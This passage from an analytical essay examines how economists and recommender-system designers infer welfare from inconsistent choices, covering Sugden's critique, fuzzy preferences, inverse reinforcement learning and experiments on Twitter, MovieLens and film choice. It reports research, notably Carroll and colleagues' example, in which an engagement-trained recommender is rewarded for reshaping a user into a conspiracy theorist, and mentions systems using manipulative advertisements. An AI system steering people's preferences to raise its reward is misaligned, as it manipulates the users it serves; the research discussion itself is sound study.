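Sugden's objection is that laundering imposes the planner's standard on the data and then presents the result as the citizen's own preference. In his analysis of the loss aversion formula, Sugden identifies three things the planner has to choose:

- a model of how citizens actually make decisions
- a theory of what consistent preferences look like
- a rule for turning the preferences in the model into consistent ones.

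Facts about the citizen limit these choices but do not settle them. A well-designed rule leaves consistent preferences alone, but when preferences are inconsistent, the result may depend on which rule the planner picked. For the homeowner who refuses the boiler, two rules that both produce consistent preferences could lead to opposite recommendations. The formula of Bleichrodt and colleagues favours buying. Sugden mentions the alternative of fitting an expected utility model directly to a person's choices. That model leaves out loss aversion, so it could treat the refusal as ordinary caution about risk and favour not buying.

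Sugden accepts this kind of adjustment when one person has to decide on behalf of another. A client who hands her savings to a financial adviser can reasonably expect a consistent plan that reflects her attitude to risk, even if she has little idea what the plan should be. But he objects when officials steer people's private choices and claim to be correcting their errors, and he demands only that paternalist officials admit to being paternalist.

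A defender of coherence accounts could reply that structural rationality is a general standard, not a planner's invention. That is a fair answer for circular preferences, but it does not help with a survey respondent Sugden imagines, who has no firm preference between two options. She leans towards one option under one framing and the other under a different framing, and sees no reason to reconsider either answer. An analyst who fills this gap in her preferences is adding something she did not supply.

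Lecouteux, who co-wrote the 2016 critique, and Mitrouchev (2026) want economists to state such standards openly. *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* sets out three values an economist might rely on. Under normative individualism, one option can be better for a person than another only if the person would choose it in at least one context, and it must be better if they would choose it in all of them. Under normative context-independence, what is better for a person does not change with the context. Under consumer sovereignty, whatever a person chooses in a given context is better for them in that context.

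If choices never depended on context, anyone who accepted normative individualism would have to accept the other two values as well. The mug experiment separates them. Suppose the typical student would keep the mug as a seller but take $5 instead of it as a chooser:

| Value | Is the mug or the $5 better for the student? |
|---|---|
| Normative individualism | It could be either |
| Normative context-independence | The same one is better in both roles, but the value does not determine which |
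| Consumer sovereignty | The mug is better for a seller and the $5 for a chooser |

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev regard normative individualism as arguably the most desirable value to keep. They show that economists may violate it by defining welfare in advance. For example, an economist who equates welfare with expected utility might recommend the boiler to a homeowner who would refuse it in every context.

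To allow for errors, they propose a weaker form of consumer sovereignty, which they call consumer autonomy. Applying it requires an account of which choices are errors, and they accept that there is no simple criterion for when economists can defer to what people choose. So the proposal does not reveal how much the student values the mug, but it does make it harder for an economist to present their own judgement of the mug's value as something they discovered about the student's preferences.

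### Preferences as ranges

*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* takes conflicting valuations as evidence that the person has a fuzzy preference, which covers a range of values with no exact value underlying it. The proposal borrows from work on uncertain beliefs. If a student asks an adviser about the chance of getting an academic job, "3.5%" will sound suspiciously precise. "Between 3% and 10%" may better reflect what the adviser knows. Similarly, the football fan who would sell his tickets for €20 in one mood and €30 in another may have no valuation more precise than €20 to €30.

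The article is mainly about policies large enough to change what people care about. In 2007 the city of Ljubljana announced a plan that included closing its centre to cars. Many residents objected, but approval was high once the closure was in place. They may have found the closure better than they had feared, in which case their later opinion is better informed. Or they may have favoured whatever arrangement was in force. Under a coherence account, we would check which opinion fits better with residents' other attitudes. But the closure may have changed those attitudes too, including how much people enjoy being outdoors and how much they mind a slower journey. It could also have changed their values-based and agentic preferences.

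The proposed remedy is to combine the range with other evidence about welfare. The boiler is worth between −€250 and +€250 to the homeowner, so a government cannot tell from preferences alone whether it should make such boilers compulsory. It could decide if a randomised trial found that households were better off with them.

The range also limits what officials may do. If the homeowner valued the boiler at between −€400 and −€100, depending on the framing, the trial's result would no longer be enough to justify making the boiler compulsory, because the homeowner would not agree with the policy under any framing. This limit rests on the principle that a welfare policy is legitimate only if it is compatible with the values of the people it affects, rather than on a theory of welfare.

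This approach uses conflicting answers without deciding between the seller and the chooser. But the range depends on which settings the analyst has examined, and a single unusual setting can widen it a great deal. In a case like Ljubljana, the range might run from firm opposition to firm support, and preferences would then hardly limit policy.

It is also unclear whether the range describes anything in a person's mind. A seller who asks $7.12 for a mug may feel certain about the price. Sugden remarks of a similar case that one could reasonably call the person's preferences imprecise, or precise but dependent on the frame. Part of the argument for the fuzzy interpretation is that welfare economists can use it, which gives them a reason to adopt it if both descriptions fit the choices equally well.

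### Judging by opportunity

In his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, Sugden proposes an "opportunity criterion" that avoids ranking the options. As Thoma explains it, the criterion counts a person as better off whenever their option set grows and they keep everything that was already in it. By this standard, a cafeteria that adds yoghurt to its cake and fruit makes every customer better off. If it only moves the fruit to the front, everyone's opportunities stay the same. Framing effects cause no difficulty, because nobody has to work out what the customers prefer. Sugden addresses his advice to citizens rather than to a planner, and argues that each citizen can see that having more opportunity is in their interest.

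The criterion leaves many comparisons unresolved. If the cafeteria replaces the cake with yoghurt, each menu has an item the other lacks, so the criterion does not rank them. Bernheim and Rangel's rule is incomplete too, and Thoma sees no clear reason to think Sugden's alternative is more helpful.

The criterion also does not separate Gertrude's case from Mary's. Taken literally, it counts an extra cup of wine on Gertrude's table as an improvement even if someone has poisoned it. Sugden could perhaps exclude the poisoned cup on the grounds that Gertrude had no opportunity to choose it knowing what it was. But Mary knew what her host was offering, so the criterion counts the second helping as a benefit to her. Sugden does not want economists to judge whether eating it was good for her. Hausman criticises the opportunity approach and thinks economists should continue to judge policies by their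 effects on people's welfare.

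## Applying the methods to recommender systems with very large option sets

By Sugden's opportunity criterion, a streaming service benefits every subscriber when it adds ten thousand films to its catalogue. But a subscriber will look at perhaps twenty titles in an evening, and on most large platforms a recommender system chooses which ones. Designers usually justify these choices by saying that the system works out what users prefer and offers it to them, a kind of justification that Sugden rejects.

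### From clicks to a ranking

*Retrieval Augmentation via User Interest Clustering* (2024) describes the standard recommendation task. A platform has users, items and a record of the interactions between them. The record consists of explicit feedback, such as star ratings, and implicit feedback, such as clicks, views and purchases. The system uses this record to predict how interested each user will be in each item, then recommends the items with the highest predicted interest.

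Designers have to decide what counts as interest. *Cross-Scenario Unified Modeling of User Interests at Billion Scale* (2025) counts a click only if the user then views the item for more than five seconds, and includes only users with at least 30 such clicks in the main feed and five on advertisements. The five-second rule screens out accidental taps, but it still counts clicks from people who took six seconds to find out that they disliked the item.

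A common way to make the predictions is collaborative filtering, which uses other people's records to fill the gaps in one person's. In a version called matrix factorization, every user and every item has a short list of numbers. The system multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the products to get a score. Suppose Lena's list is (2, 1). A film with the list (3, 0) scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6 for her, and a film with (1, 2) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, so the first film ranks higher. Training adjusts the numbers until the scores fit the recorded behaviour as closely as possible, and nobody chooses what each number stands for.

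The scores therefore estimate U, the value that choices reveal under whatever framing the platform used. Some researchers nevertheless build V, the stable ranking, into their models. *Cold-start Recommendation by Personalized Embedding Region Elicitation* (2024), which deals with users who have no record yet, gives each user a true position among the items, and this position stays fixed while the system asks questions. Under the model, a user who likes one film but dislikes another that lies closer to this position has answered inconsistently. This may be a sensible simplification for suggesting films, but it assumes that a stable ranking exists, which Infante and colleagues doubt.

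Khosrowi and Beck object to the usual account of such systems, in which the software estimates people's preferences and uses the estimates to recommend items that are good for them. They point out that this account also serves to justify the systems, because it makes preference satisfaction the standard of welfare and credits recommenders with improving welfare. They call the justification "severely undertheorized and defective". In their view, the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and it refers vaguely to economic theories that decades of behavioural research and philosophy have contradicted.

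Accurate prediction cannot supply the missing account. A system could predict without error that someone will open an article and regret it.

This criticism does not imply that recommenders make people worse off. Someone who discovers a favourite band through a recommendation has benefited, whatever theory the engineers held. A designer could also fall back on Hausman's evidential account and treat clicks only as evidence of what is good for people. But Khosrowi and Beck question whether recommenders work with any genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare, so the designer would have to show that clicks are good evidence. Hausman's comparisons are a natural way to try, and they require several framings of the same choice, an informed and competent chooser, and preferences that do not change between trials.

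### A million items under two framings

To compare framings, an analyst needs a user who has faced the same choice at least twice, but users of a large platform have never faced most of the possible choices. Neidhardt (2026) tells students in *Beyond Personalization* that people choose from what a platform shows them, not from everything on it. She adds that recommendations reportedly drive more than 70% of the time people spend watching YouTube. A user's record contains no click on a video whether the system never showed it to them or they saw it and ignored it.

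Most of the items a user does see appear in only one setting. A user may see a film once, at the top of the home page on a Friday night, and never further down the page on a Sunday morning. The platform can easily shuffle positions across users and measure how many extra clicks the top position gets. But as with the pension forms, comparing groups does not establish what Lena would have done with the other layout.

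The platform could instead ask Lena directly. With a catalogue of one million items, the number of different pairs is:

1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2 ≈ 500 billion

At one comparison per second, she would need almost 16,000 years. If her preferences are transitive, she can skip most of the questions, because her answers about A and B and about B and C may already settle A and C. The platform can then build a sorted list by comparing each new item with the one in the middle, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Halving a million about 20 times leaves a single place, so the whole list takes roughly:

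1,000,000 × 20 = 20 million comparisons

At one comparison per second, without sleep, that takes about 230 days. Doing it under two framings takes 40 million comparisons and about 460 days. The shortcut also assumes transitivity, one of the properties an analyst would want to test. If Lena's preferences are cyclic, the procedure still produces a ranking, but that ranking could depend on the order of the questions.

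These figures exaggerate the difficulty in one respect, because a recommender does not need the whole ranking. If Lena's preferences are transitive, finding her ten favourites takes only slightly more than a million comparisons, or about 12 days. An analyst could also test a random sample of pairs. If Lena gives the same answer under both framings for 180 pairs out of 200, then around 90% of her preferences across the catalogue probably stay the same under that change of framing. But most random pairs are easy, such as a thriller she would love against a golf tutorial. Her top ten depends on choices between items she likes about equally, where framing matters most.

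One second per comparison is also enough only if the person already knows both items. Watching a million one-minute videos once each would take nearly two years.

### What users know and how they choose

According to *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), users often know too little about the available items to have fully formed preferences among them. The article suggests that using the system helps people construct their preferences, which is Slovic's idea applied to a catalogue. That idea seems more plausible here than it did for mugs, since few people can have held a view about a video they didn't know existed.

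Recommendations give people some of the knowledge they lack about their options. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment on a film recommendation site. They randomly varied which films the site recommended to each user and asked users what they expected of films they had not watched. The recommendations increased viewing by more than awareness alone would explain. They also changed users' beliefs about the films and made users less uncertain about them.

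So a click on a recommended film rests partly on a belief that the platform provided. If the belief is accurate, the recommendation has done some laundering by removing ignorance. If the film disappoints, the recommendation has created the kind of error that laundering should remove. Because the click looks the same in both cases, a rating given after watching is better evidence, but users can give such ratings only to films they chose to watch. For the rest of the catalogue, a platform could compare what people pick before and after reading a synopsis, much as Allcott and Taubinsky did with light bulbs. It would have to do this for each item, and the synopsis would also frame the choice.

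Competence is a separate matter, since a person can know a catalogue well and still choose badly from it. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) observes that users often lack the time, capacity or motivation to decide rationally, and fall back on habits and defaults. An algorithm trained on such behaviour treats what people do as what they would endorse. The article accepts that habit usually serves people well, so an analyst cannot discard every quick choice. Someone who always plays the same album while cooking may have chosen it quickly because they know exactly what they like.

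Some researchers try to identify which recorded choices reveal what a user values. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user whose reflective System 2 decides whether to engage with the content and whose impulsive System 1 decides how long to continue. Under these assumptions, the decision to engage is some evidence of what the user values, while the length of the session mostly measures how hard it was to stop. That would be a serious problem for any platform that optimises watch time. But people also open apps out of habit, such as while waiting for a lift, so reflection probably doesn't govern the start of a session as fully as it does in the model.

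Even a deliberate choice may be hard to interpret. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, notes that people may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they are checking whether it is true, and that watch time alone cannot reliably distinguish these reasons. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (2024) gives the example of people who complain about the angry tone of online debate but still engage with posts that provoke outrage. They may be giving in to impulse, underestimating the cumulative harm or lacking alternatives.

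In October 2026 Facebook introduced controls that let users describe their interests in their own words, which the system combines with its existing signals. Trattner asks what should happen when the instruction conflicts with what the user does next. Suppose someone writes "less celebrity gossip" and then opens three stories about a film star's divorce. The instruction plays the same role here as Joe's regret at the mirror did in the argument over the cake. As with the regret, the instruction is better evidence of what the user prefers if they would repeat it while reading the third story.

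Comparing how well such signals predict behaviour, the usual way of choosing between them, does not help. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reports that designers have largely moved away from stated preferences because these predict behaviour less well. If behaviour is biased, a signal free of the bias should predict it less well, since prediction tests which signal is closer to U.

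### Recommendations that change what they measure

It is also hard to ensure that preferences stay stable between trials. Franklin and colleagues argue that behaviour often precedes a preference and creates it, so a recommendation that changes what people do can also change what they like. The system then trains on the resulting behaviour. In the laboratory study *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) could measure people's preferences before showing them any recommendations. Platforms can seldom do this, because most of their records come from people who were already using them.

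Training can reward a system for changing people. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob does not want to see them and rates the first one at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100, so the total after three is +100. If the designers train the system to maximise the sum of Bob's ratings, each as he gives it at the time, over more than two steps, its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by trial and error to maximise engagement over time have roughly this objective, although nobody specified it explicitly.

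Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him in this case. But if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would make the system show him conspiracy theories forever and discourage him from changing his mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either permitted influence that seems objectionable or was so cautious that the system would do nothing in many settings.

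Bob's case is invented and its numbers are convenient. A gentler process may be more common and harder to notice. In the mathematical model in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), the system recognises users by their attributes. One user has the attributes (1, 0), another has (0, 1) and a third has (0.9, 0.1). The system has little data on the third user, so it gives that person recommendations similar to the first user's, and in the long run the two users' preferences become identical. If the third user's attributes are (0.1, 0.9) instead, that person ends up with the second user's preferences. When similar users visit more often, the system can tell them apart, and their preferences diverge.

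An analyst who examined the records afterwards would find strong evidence that similar users like similar things, the assumption that justifies collaborative filtering, even though the recommendations had produced the similarity. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, want researchers to pay more attention to predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. Where this influence is strong, a recommender's accuracy is poor evidence that users had the preference before they saw the recommendation.

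Accurate predictions also do not guarantee that people are pleased with the result. *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* (Salvador, 2026) describes an economic model by Samsun Knight of the University of Toronto in which repeated exposure changes people's tastes. In the model, the system becomes very good at predicting each choice while the service becomes less satisfying.

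Some changes in preference are welcome. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that recommendations can help people understand themselves, because they prompt people to question who they are, and that the choices people make in response become part of them. A listener who hears jazz through a recommendation and comes to love it has a new preference, not a distorted version of an old one. An analyst therefore has to let V vary with time, t:

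U(x, f, t) = V(x, t) + b(x, f, t)

If the listener plays more jazz in June than in January, V may have risen, or the platform may have put jazz at the top of the page. Comparing the two months cannot distinguish these explanations. Comparing two layouts within one afternoon would avoid this problem, but people may remember their first answer.

### Generalizing from features and similar users

A defender of recommenders can reply that nobody needs a million separate judgements. Lena does not like films one at a time. She likes dry humour and dislikes long running times, and these two facts settle a great many pairs of films she has never heard of. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (2026) takes this view, holding that people form preferences over items' features and not over the items themselves. If there are k features, and x₁ to xₖ measure how much of each an item has, then:

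V(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

With 50 features, an analyst has to find 50 weights instead of a million values. A few hundred well-chosen questions might be enough, and asking them under two framings would take an evening.

In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues provide good evidence that this kind of generalization works for prediction. They gave a large language model descriptions of items and a user's past reviews, without training it on anybody's clicks. On data from Amazon and Goodreads, it predicted choices about as well as collaborative filtering trained on around a million interactions, although the number needed to match it ranged from 300,000 to 10 million depending on the dataset. They also had language models reduce the text to thousands of item characteristics and each user's stated preferences about them, which predicted choices just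 as well as the full text.

Reviews meet some of Hausman's conditions better than clicks do. A reviewer has usually used the product, has had time to think about it, and gives reasons that apply to other products. A click records only that someone chose something. But Cruz and colleagues scored their models on how well they predicted users' later choices, so the test cannot show that reviews bring an analyst closer to V.

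To get from features to laundered preferences, the analyst has to assume that V depends only on features in the model and that each feature carries the same weight in every item. The weights must also hold across settings, so that dry humour matters as much to Lena on a crowded train as at home. The most demanding assumption is that bias does not depend on the same features. If the bias is also a weighted sum of those features, with weights c₁ to cₖ, the analyst can estimate only the combined weights w + c from people's choices, not w and c separately.

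Take Omar, who reads news on his phone. Suppose that he really values depth at 3 and alarm at −1, but that in a hurried scroll, alarming headlines get an extra 3 from him. His clicks then reveal a weight of 2 on alarm:

| | Depth | Alarm | V = 3 × depth − alarm | U = 3 × depth + 2 × alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on hospital funding | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Story about a mystery virus | 1 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

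The system puts the virus story first, although the report would serve Omar's laundered preferences much better. More clicks will make the estimated weight of 2 more precise without moving it towards −1. A reader who enjoys alarming news and has no bias would produce exactly the same clicks.

Records from similar users do not correct the error if those users share the bias. If half the country opens alarming stories in a hurry, other people's data will reinforce the pattern in Omar's. Noise that favours neither option can also distort recommendations. Suppose 80 listeners in 100 prefer pop and 20 prefer jazz, and their listening records indicate the right preference three times in four. The records will suggest jazz for 15 jazz fans and 20 pop fans. Someone whose record suggests jazz is therefore still more likely to be a pop fan, so a system designed to maximise correct recommendations will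 recommend pop to all 100. In *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, Haupt (2025) proves that symmetric noise of this kind concentrates recommendations and makes consumer welfare more unequal.

Researchers can measure how much such errors worsen recommendations only when they already know V. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) tests recommenders on 250 simulated city-dwellers and compares them with an "oracle" that is given each person's exact preferences and so achieves the best possible result. Because the researchers wrote those preferences into the simulation, it can fairly test whether a method finds V when V exists, but it can't show whether real people have a V.

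### Goals and errors in the same behaviour

Omar's two possible sets of weights are a mild case of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study it in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from what they do. They describe a person by two things. One is a reward function R, which gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. The other is a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy π, the action the person takes in every situation:

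p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. The theorem grants the observer complete knowledge of what the person would do in every possible situation, which is far more than any platform has, so collecting more data cannot help. Consider a viewer who watches three episodes of a series every night and sleeps badly:

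| What the viewer wants | How the viewer plans |
|---|---|
| To watch three episodes every night | Perfectly |
| Nothing at all | By routine, whatever the goal |
| Never to watch three episodes | By always doing the worst thing for the goal |
| Some entertainment and enough sleep | Well, except when tired |

All four descriptions fit. Most people would pick the last one, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor, the principle of favouring the simplest explanation that fits, does not single it out. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Descriptions like the first three need little more than a copy of the behaviour itself, so they are among the simplest available. Every description also has an opposite of about the same length, in which the person wants the reverse and plans in reverse.

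The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the sensible description is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible description is longer than the silly ones, though their argument is persuasive. In an experiment on anchoring, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. A full description would have to specify how large that bias is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

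In physics this ambiguity would be harmless because, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, a scientist can use either of two theories that always make the same predictions. A recommender that only forecast behaviour could likewise use any of the descriptions. But one meant to serve the viewer has to act on the viewer's goal, and the first description favours starting the next episode automatically, while the last may favour a reminder to go to bed.

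Armstrong and Mindermann explain that people can guess one another's goals, and often agree, because they share what the paper calls normative assumptions, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. This does not refute the theorem, because such beliefs do not come from observing behaviour alone. They easily rule out the viewer who always does the worst thing, but they help less with Omar, because people might well disagree about whether somebody who keeps opening alarming stories enjoys them.

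Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make random errors but choose better options more often. The usual formula makes the probability of choosing x proportional to e raised to the power V(x), where V(x) is the value the person places on x. Someone who picks film A over film B 73% of the time then values A one unit more than B. This works well if the errors are random. If A always appears first and gets extra clicks because of its position, the formula counts that effect as taste.

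Other assumptions describe the bias more closely. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) supposes that each item has an enrichment value and a temptation value. It estimates both from people's behaviour and from their reports about items on the platform and about what they would otherwise be doing, with some assumptions about those outside options. The paper cites related work that uses the "show me less of this" button as an anchor, a signal that researchers trust to reflect what users value. Both methods use evidence beyond ordinary clicks, but they have to assume that some of what people report or request is closer to V than their other behaviour is. This assumption can fail, for example when a user presses the button on an excellent film because they saw it last week.

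Modelling a person's bias in detail does not always identify a single goal. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers people who discount the future in ways that can make them change their minds as a reward gets closer, and finds that several goals can remain possible even with unlimited data. If the model is wrong, the inferred goal may be wrong too. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) holds that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely right, so it is important to know how much a small error in the model can change the conclusion.

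An analyst could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, an analyst could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the analyst would still have to trust that the labels in the code meant what they seemed to mean, and nobody has a labelled version of a human brain.

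In practice, it would help to watch Alice play other games, such as ones where she already knows Bob's cards. A platform can also watch Omar read both at leisure and in a hurry. If he skips the alarming stories when he has time, most people would conclude that the hurried clicks were the mistake. They would be assuming that people judge better at leisure, which is reasonable for news but perhaps less so for dance music.

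The same gap makes it hard to say when a recommender has manipulated somebody. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a system may show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from the sales that they like the products. They define overriding a person's preferences as putting them in a situation where their behaviour serves their reward function badly. By this definition, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist overrides his preferences if his original reward function is the right one, but not if his tastes have changed, and his clicks are compatible with either explanation.

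## Experiments on what recommender users prefer, 2022 to 2026

Researchers can change the conditions in which people click, or ask people what they want, to learn more than they could from ordinary click records. Several teams have done this on real or simulated platforms, often starting from the idea that people respond to content both impulsively and reflectively.

### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The guest may love crisps, or may wish the host would move the bowl out of reach. The paper's model assumes that the platform, like the host, wants only to make people happy, so any harm comes from mistaking what they consume for what they prefer.

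Each user in the model has an impulsive System 1 and a reflective System 2, and looks at items one after another. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to System 2 while System 2 is still interested.
- W is what the same time would be worth to System 2 away from the platform.
- q is the chance, after each item, that System 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks System 1, so that the user carries on without deciding to. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this moreishness.

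System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that the user would like to leave, but can do so only when an item fails to hook System 1. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one wastes time worth W. Therefore:

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, System 2 never opens the app. Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1:

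| | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Content that stays worthwhile for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish content | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Even more moreish content | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Content more moreish than that | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The platform can lengthen visits from five items to eight by making its content worthwhile for longer or by making it harder to put down (increasing its "moreishness"). The user gains 8 in the first case and 2 in the second, but a platform that records only the length of visits cannot tell the two apart. If it keeps increasing moreishness, visits grow until the user gains nothing from them, and then the user abruptly quits.

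Moreish content may also be more enjoyable. Suppose the value of an item rises with its moreishness, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. The user then does best when p is 0.5, with six items per visit and a net benefit of 6. Visits are longest when p is about 0.9, at nearly 14 items, but the net benefit is then zero. Longer visits are therefore a sign of happier users only up to p = 0.5, after which they are a sign of less happy users.

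The model assumes that V exists by treating System 2's preferences as the person's actual ones, so it does not test whether people have laundered preferences. A user's decision to visit at all is better evidence of those preferences than the length of the visit, but even in the model it shows only that the net benefit is not negative. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) conclude in *The Inversion Problem* that algorithms should try to infer people's mental states as well as predict their behaviour.

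### Choosing films in a hurry

Giving people less time is one way to make them rely more on impulse. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) asked 981 Americans to choose four films from a set of 42 and promised them a link to watch one of their choices. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name suggested a particular race and gender. Some participants had five minutes, were warned that this was not much time, and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. Others had 15 minutes and were told that this was plenty.

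Participants chose films recommended by people outside their own group about 17% to 18% of the time. They were more likely to choose a film if the recommender's name suggested someone from their own group, by 3.1 percentage points when hurried and 1.4 points when unhurried. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. On average, the first ranked films recommended by the participant's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, and the second ranked them about one place higher.

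This is close to Hausman's comparison of how well people can think, because the films are the same and only the time pressure differs. The analyst also knows in advance that the recommender's name is not part of the film. The name could still be a useful hint, because tastes in film differ somewhat by race and gender, and a person with no time to read reviews might sensibly trust a stranger who seems similar. Agan and colleagues reply that the name should then have mattered to unhurried participants too. But it would have mattered less to them if they had read the reviews.

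The result is also fragile. In a second experiment, with 753 white men, the own-group advantage was 0.5 points when they chose in a hurry and 0.8 points when they had more time, and neither figure was statistically significant. The algorithm trained on the hurried choices still moved own-group films up by 3.3 places, and the one trained on the slower choices moved them up by 1.9. This can happen because an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which removes noise, and because a ranking can turn a tiny difference in the predicted chance of a click into a gap of several places.

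The researchers looked for the same pattern on Facebook. They had 662 American users share their screens and rate how much they wanted to see friends' posts near the top of their News Feed. Among posts with the same rating, the algorithm ranked those by friends of another race lower. The researchers detected no such gap in Facebook's list of suggested friends among 436 of the users. In a separate survey, people reported thinking harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post, which fits the theory that algorithms pick up more bias from hasty behaviour. Audits comparing Hindus and Muslims in India gave similar results.

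But the two algorithms differ in many other ways. The researchers also asked how familiar each suggested friend was, which is a different question from how much the user wanted to see a post.

Agan and colleagues call unhurried choices "preferences" for convenience, and accept that nobody can know a person's true preferences for certain. Their film experiment gives some reason to trust hurried clicks less, but only for the group as a whole, because each participant chose under just one condition.

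### What Twitter users said they wanted

Platforms could also compare what people do with what they say. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm, which predicts engagement, would have shown each person. They also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

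The algorithm's tweets scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the time-ordered feed. Its political tweets scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than that feed's political tweets, and readers judged their authors considerably angrier. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site.

For political tweets, engagement and stated preference point in opposite directions. As with the gamblers' choices and prices, the disagreement alone does not show which measure is better. One reason to favour the statements is that participants had to consider each tweet instead of scrolling past it. But rating about twenty tweets in a paid survey is an unusual setting, and some people may have reported what they thought they ought to want.

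Milli and colleagues also built each participant a feed from the ten highest-rated tweets. It contained less anger and partisan content than the engagement feed. Almost all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from dropping tweets by the participant's political opponents and tweets that attacked the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds.

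In politics, people's considered answers favoured their own side at least as much as the engagement algorithm did, which complicates the idea that favouring one's own group is a hasty mistake. Milli and colleagues suggest that this may partly be a deliberate preference. The small pool of tweets may also explain it. The engagement algorithm had selected about half of them, so people may have had few polite tweets from opponents to choose from.

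Participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. The researchers first broke ties at random. When they instead put the less hostile of two tied tweets first, the feed showed much less hostility towards opponents and did not shift further towards the participant's own side. Every rating still counted, but the researchers supplied the preference for civility between tied tweets.

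The time-ordered feed is not a neutral baseline either, because people often follow accounts that an algorithm has shown them. There is evidence that such influence can last. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a time-ordered feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithm increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching away from it had no comparable effect. An analyst who compared feeds by showing one person each in turn might therefore get different answers depending on which came first.

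### What a recommendation adds

A person may watch a recommended film because they would have wanted to anyway, because the recommendation told them something about the film, or because it brought the film to their attention. Aridor and colleagues designed their MovieLens experiment to separate these reasons. For each of more than 1,000 users, they took the 750 films that the site's algorithm rated best for that person and randomly divided them into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. It did not recommend films from the second, but the researchers surveyed users about what they expected of them. They neither recommended nor asked about films in the third.

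| | Films watched over six months |
|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.2% |
| Mentioned in surveys only | 1.4% |
| Available for recommendation, and mentioned in surveys | 3.0% |

Recommendations also led users to look up more details about a film, while survey questions did not. Users' beliefs changed mainly about films they had been unsure of, and their expectations moved towards the site's prediction. The site does not show films or make money from them, so it had no commercial reason to steer users.

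Like Allcott and Taubinsky's light bulb experiment, this one varies what people know, but on a working platform. A survey question is weaker exposure than a place on a recommendations page, where a user may see the same film repeatedly, so some of the difference between 1.4% and 3.0% could come from prominence. Also, moving towards the site's prediction is learning only if the prediction is accurate, which ratings given after watching could test.

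*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) models the choices of two million Netflix users among about 7,000 titles. Its model gives each title a value that depends on what the user has watched before, and adds a bonus if Netflix recommends it. This is the equation U = V + b, with b restricted to the effect of the recommendation.

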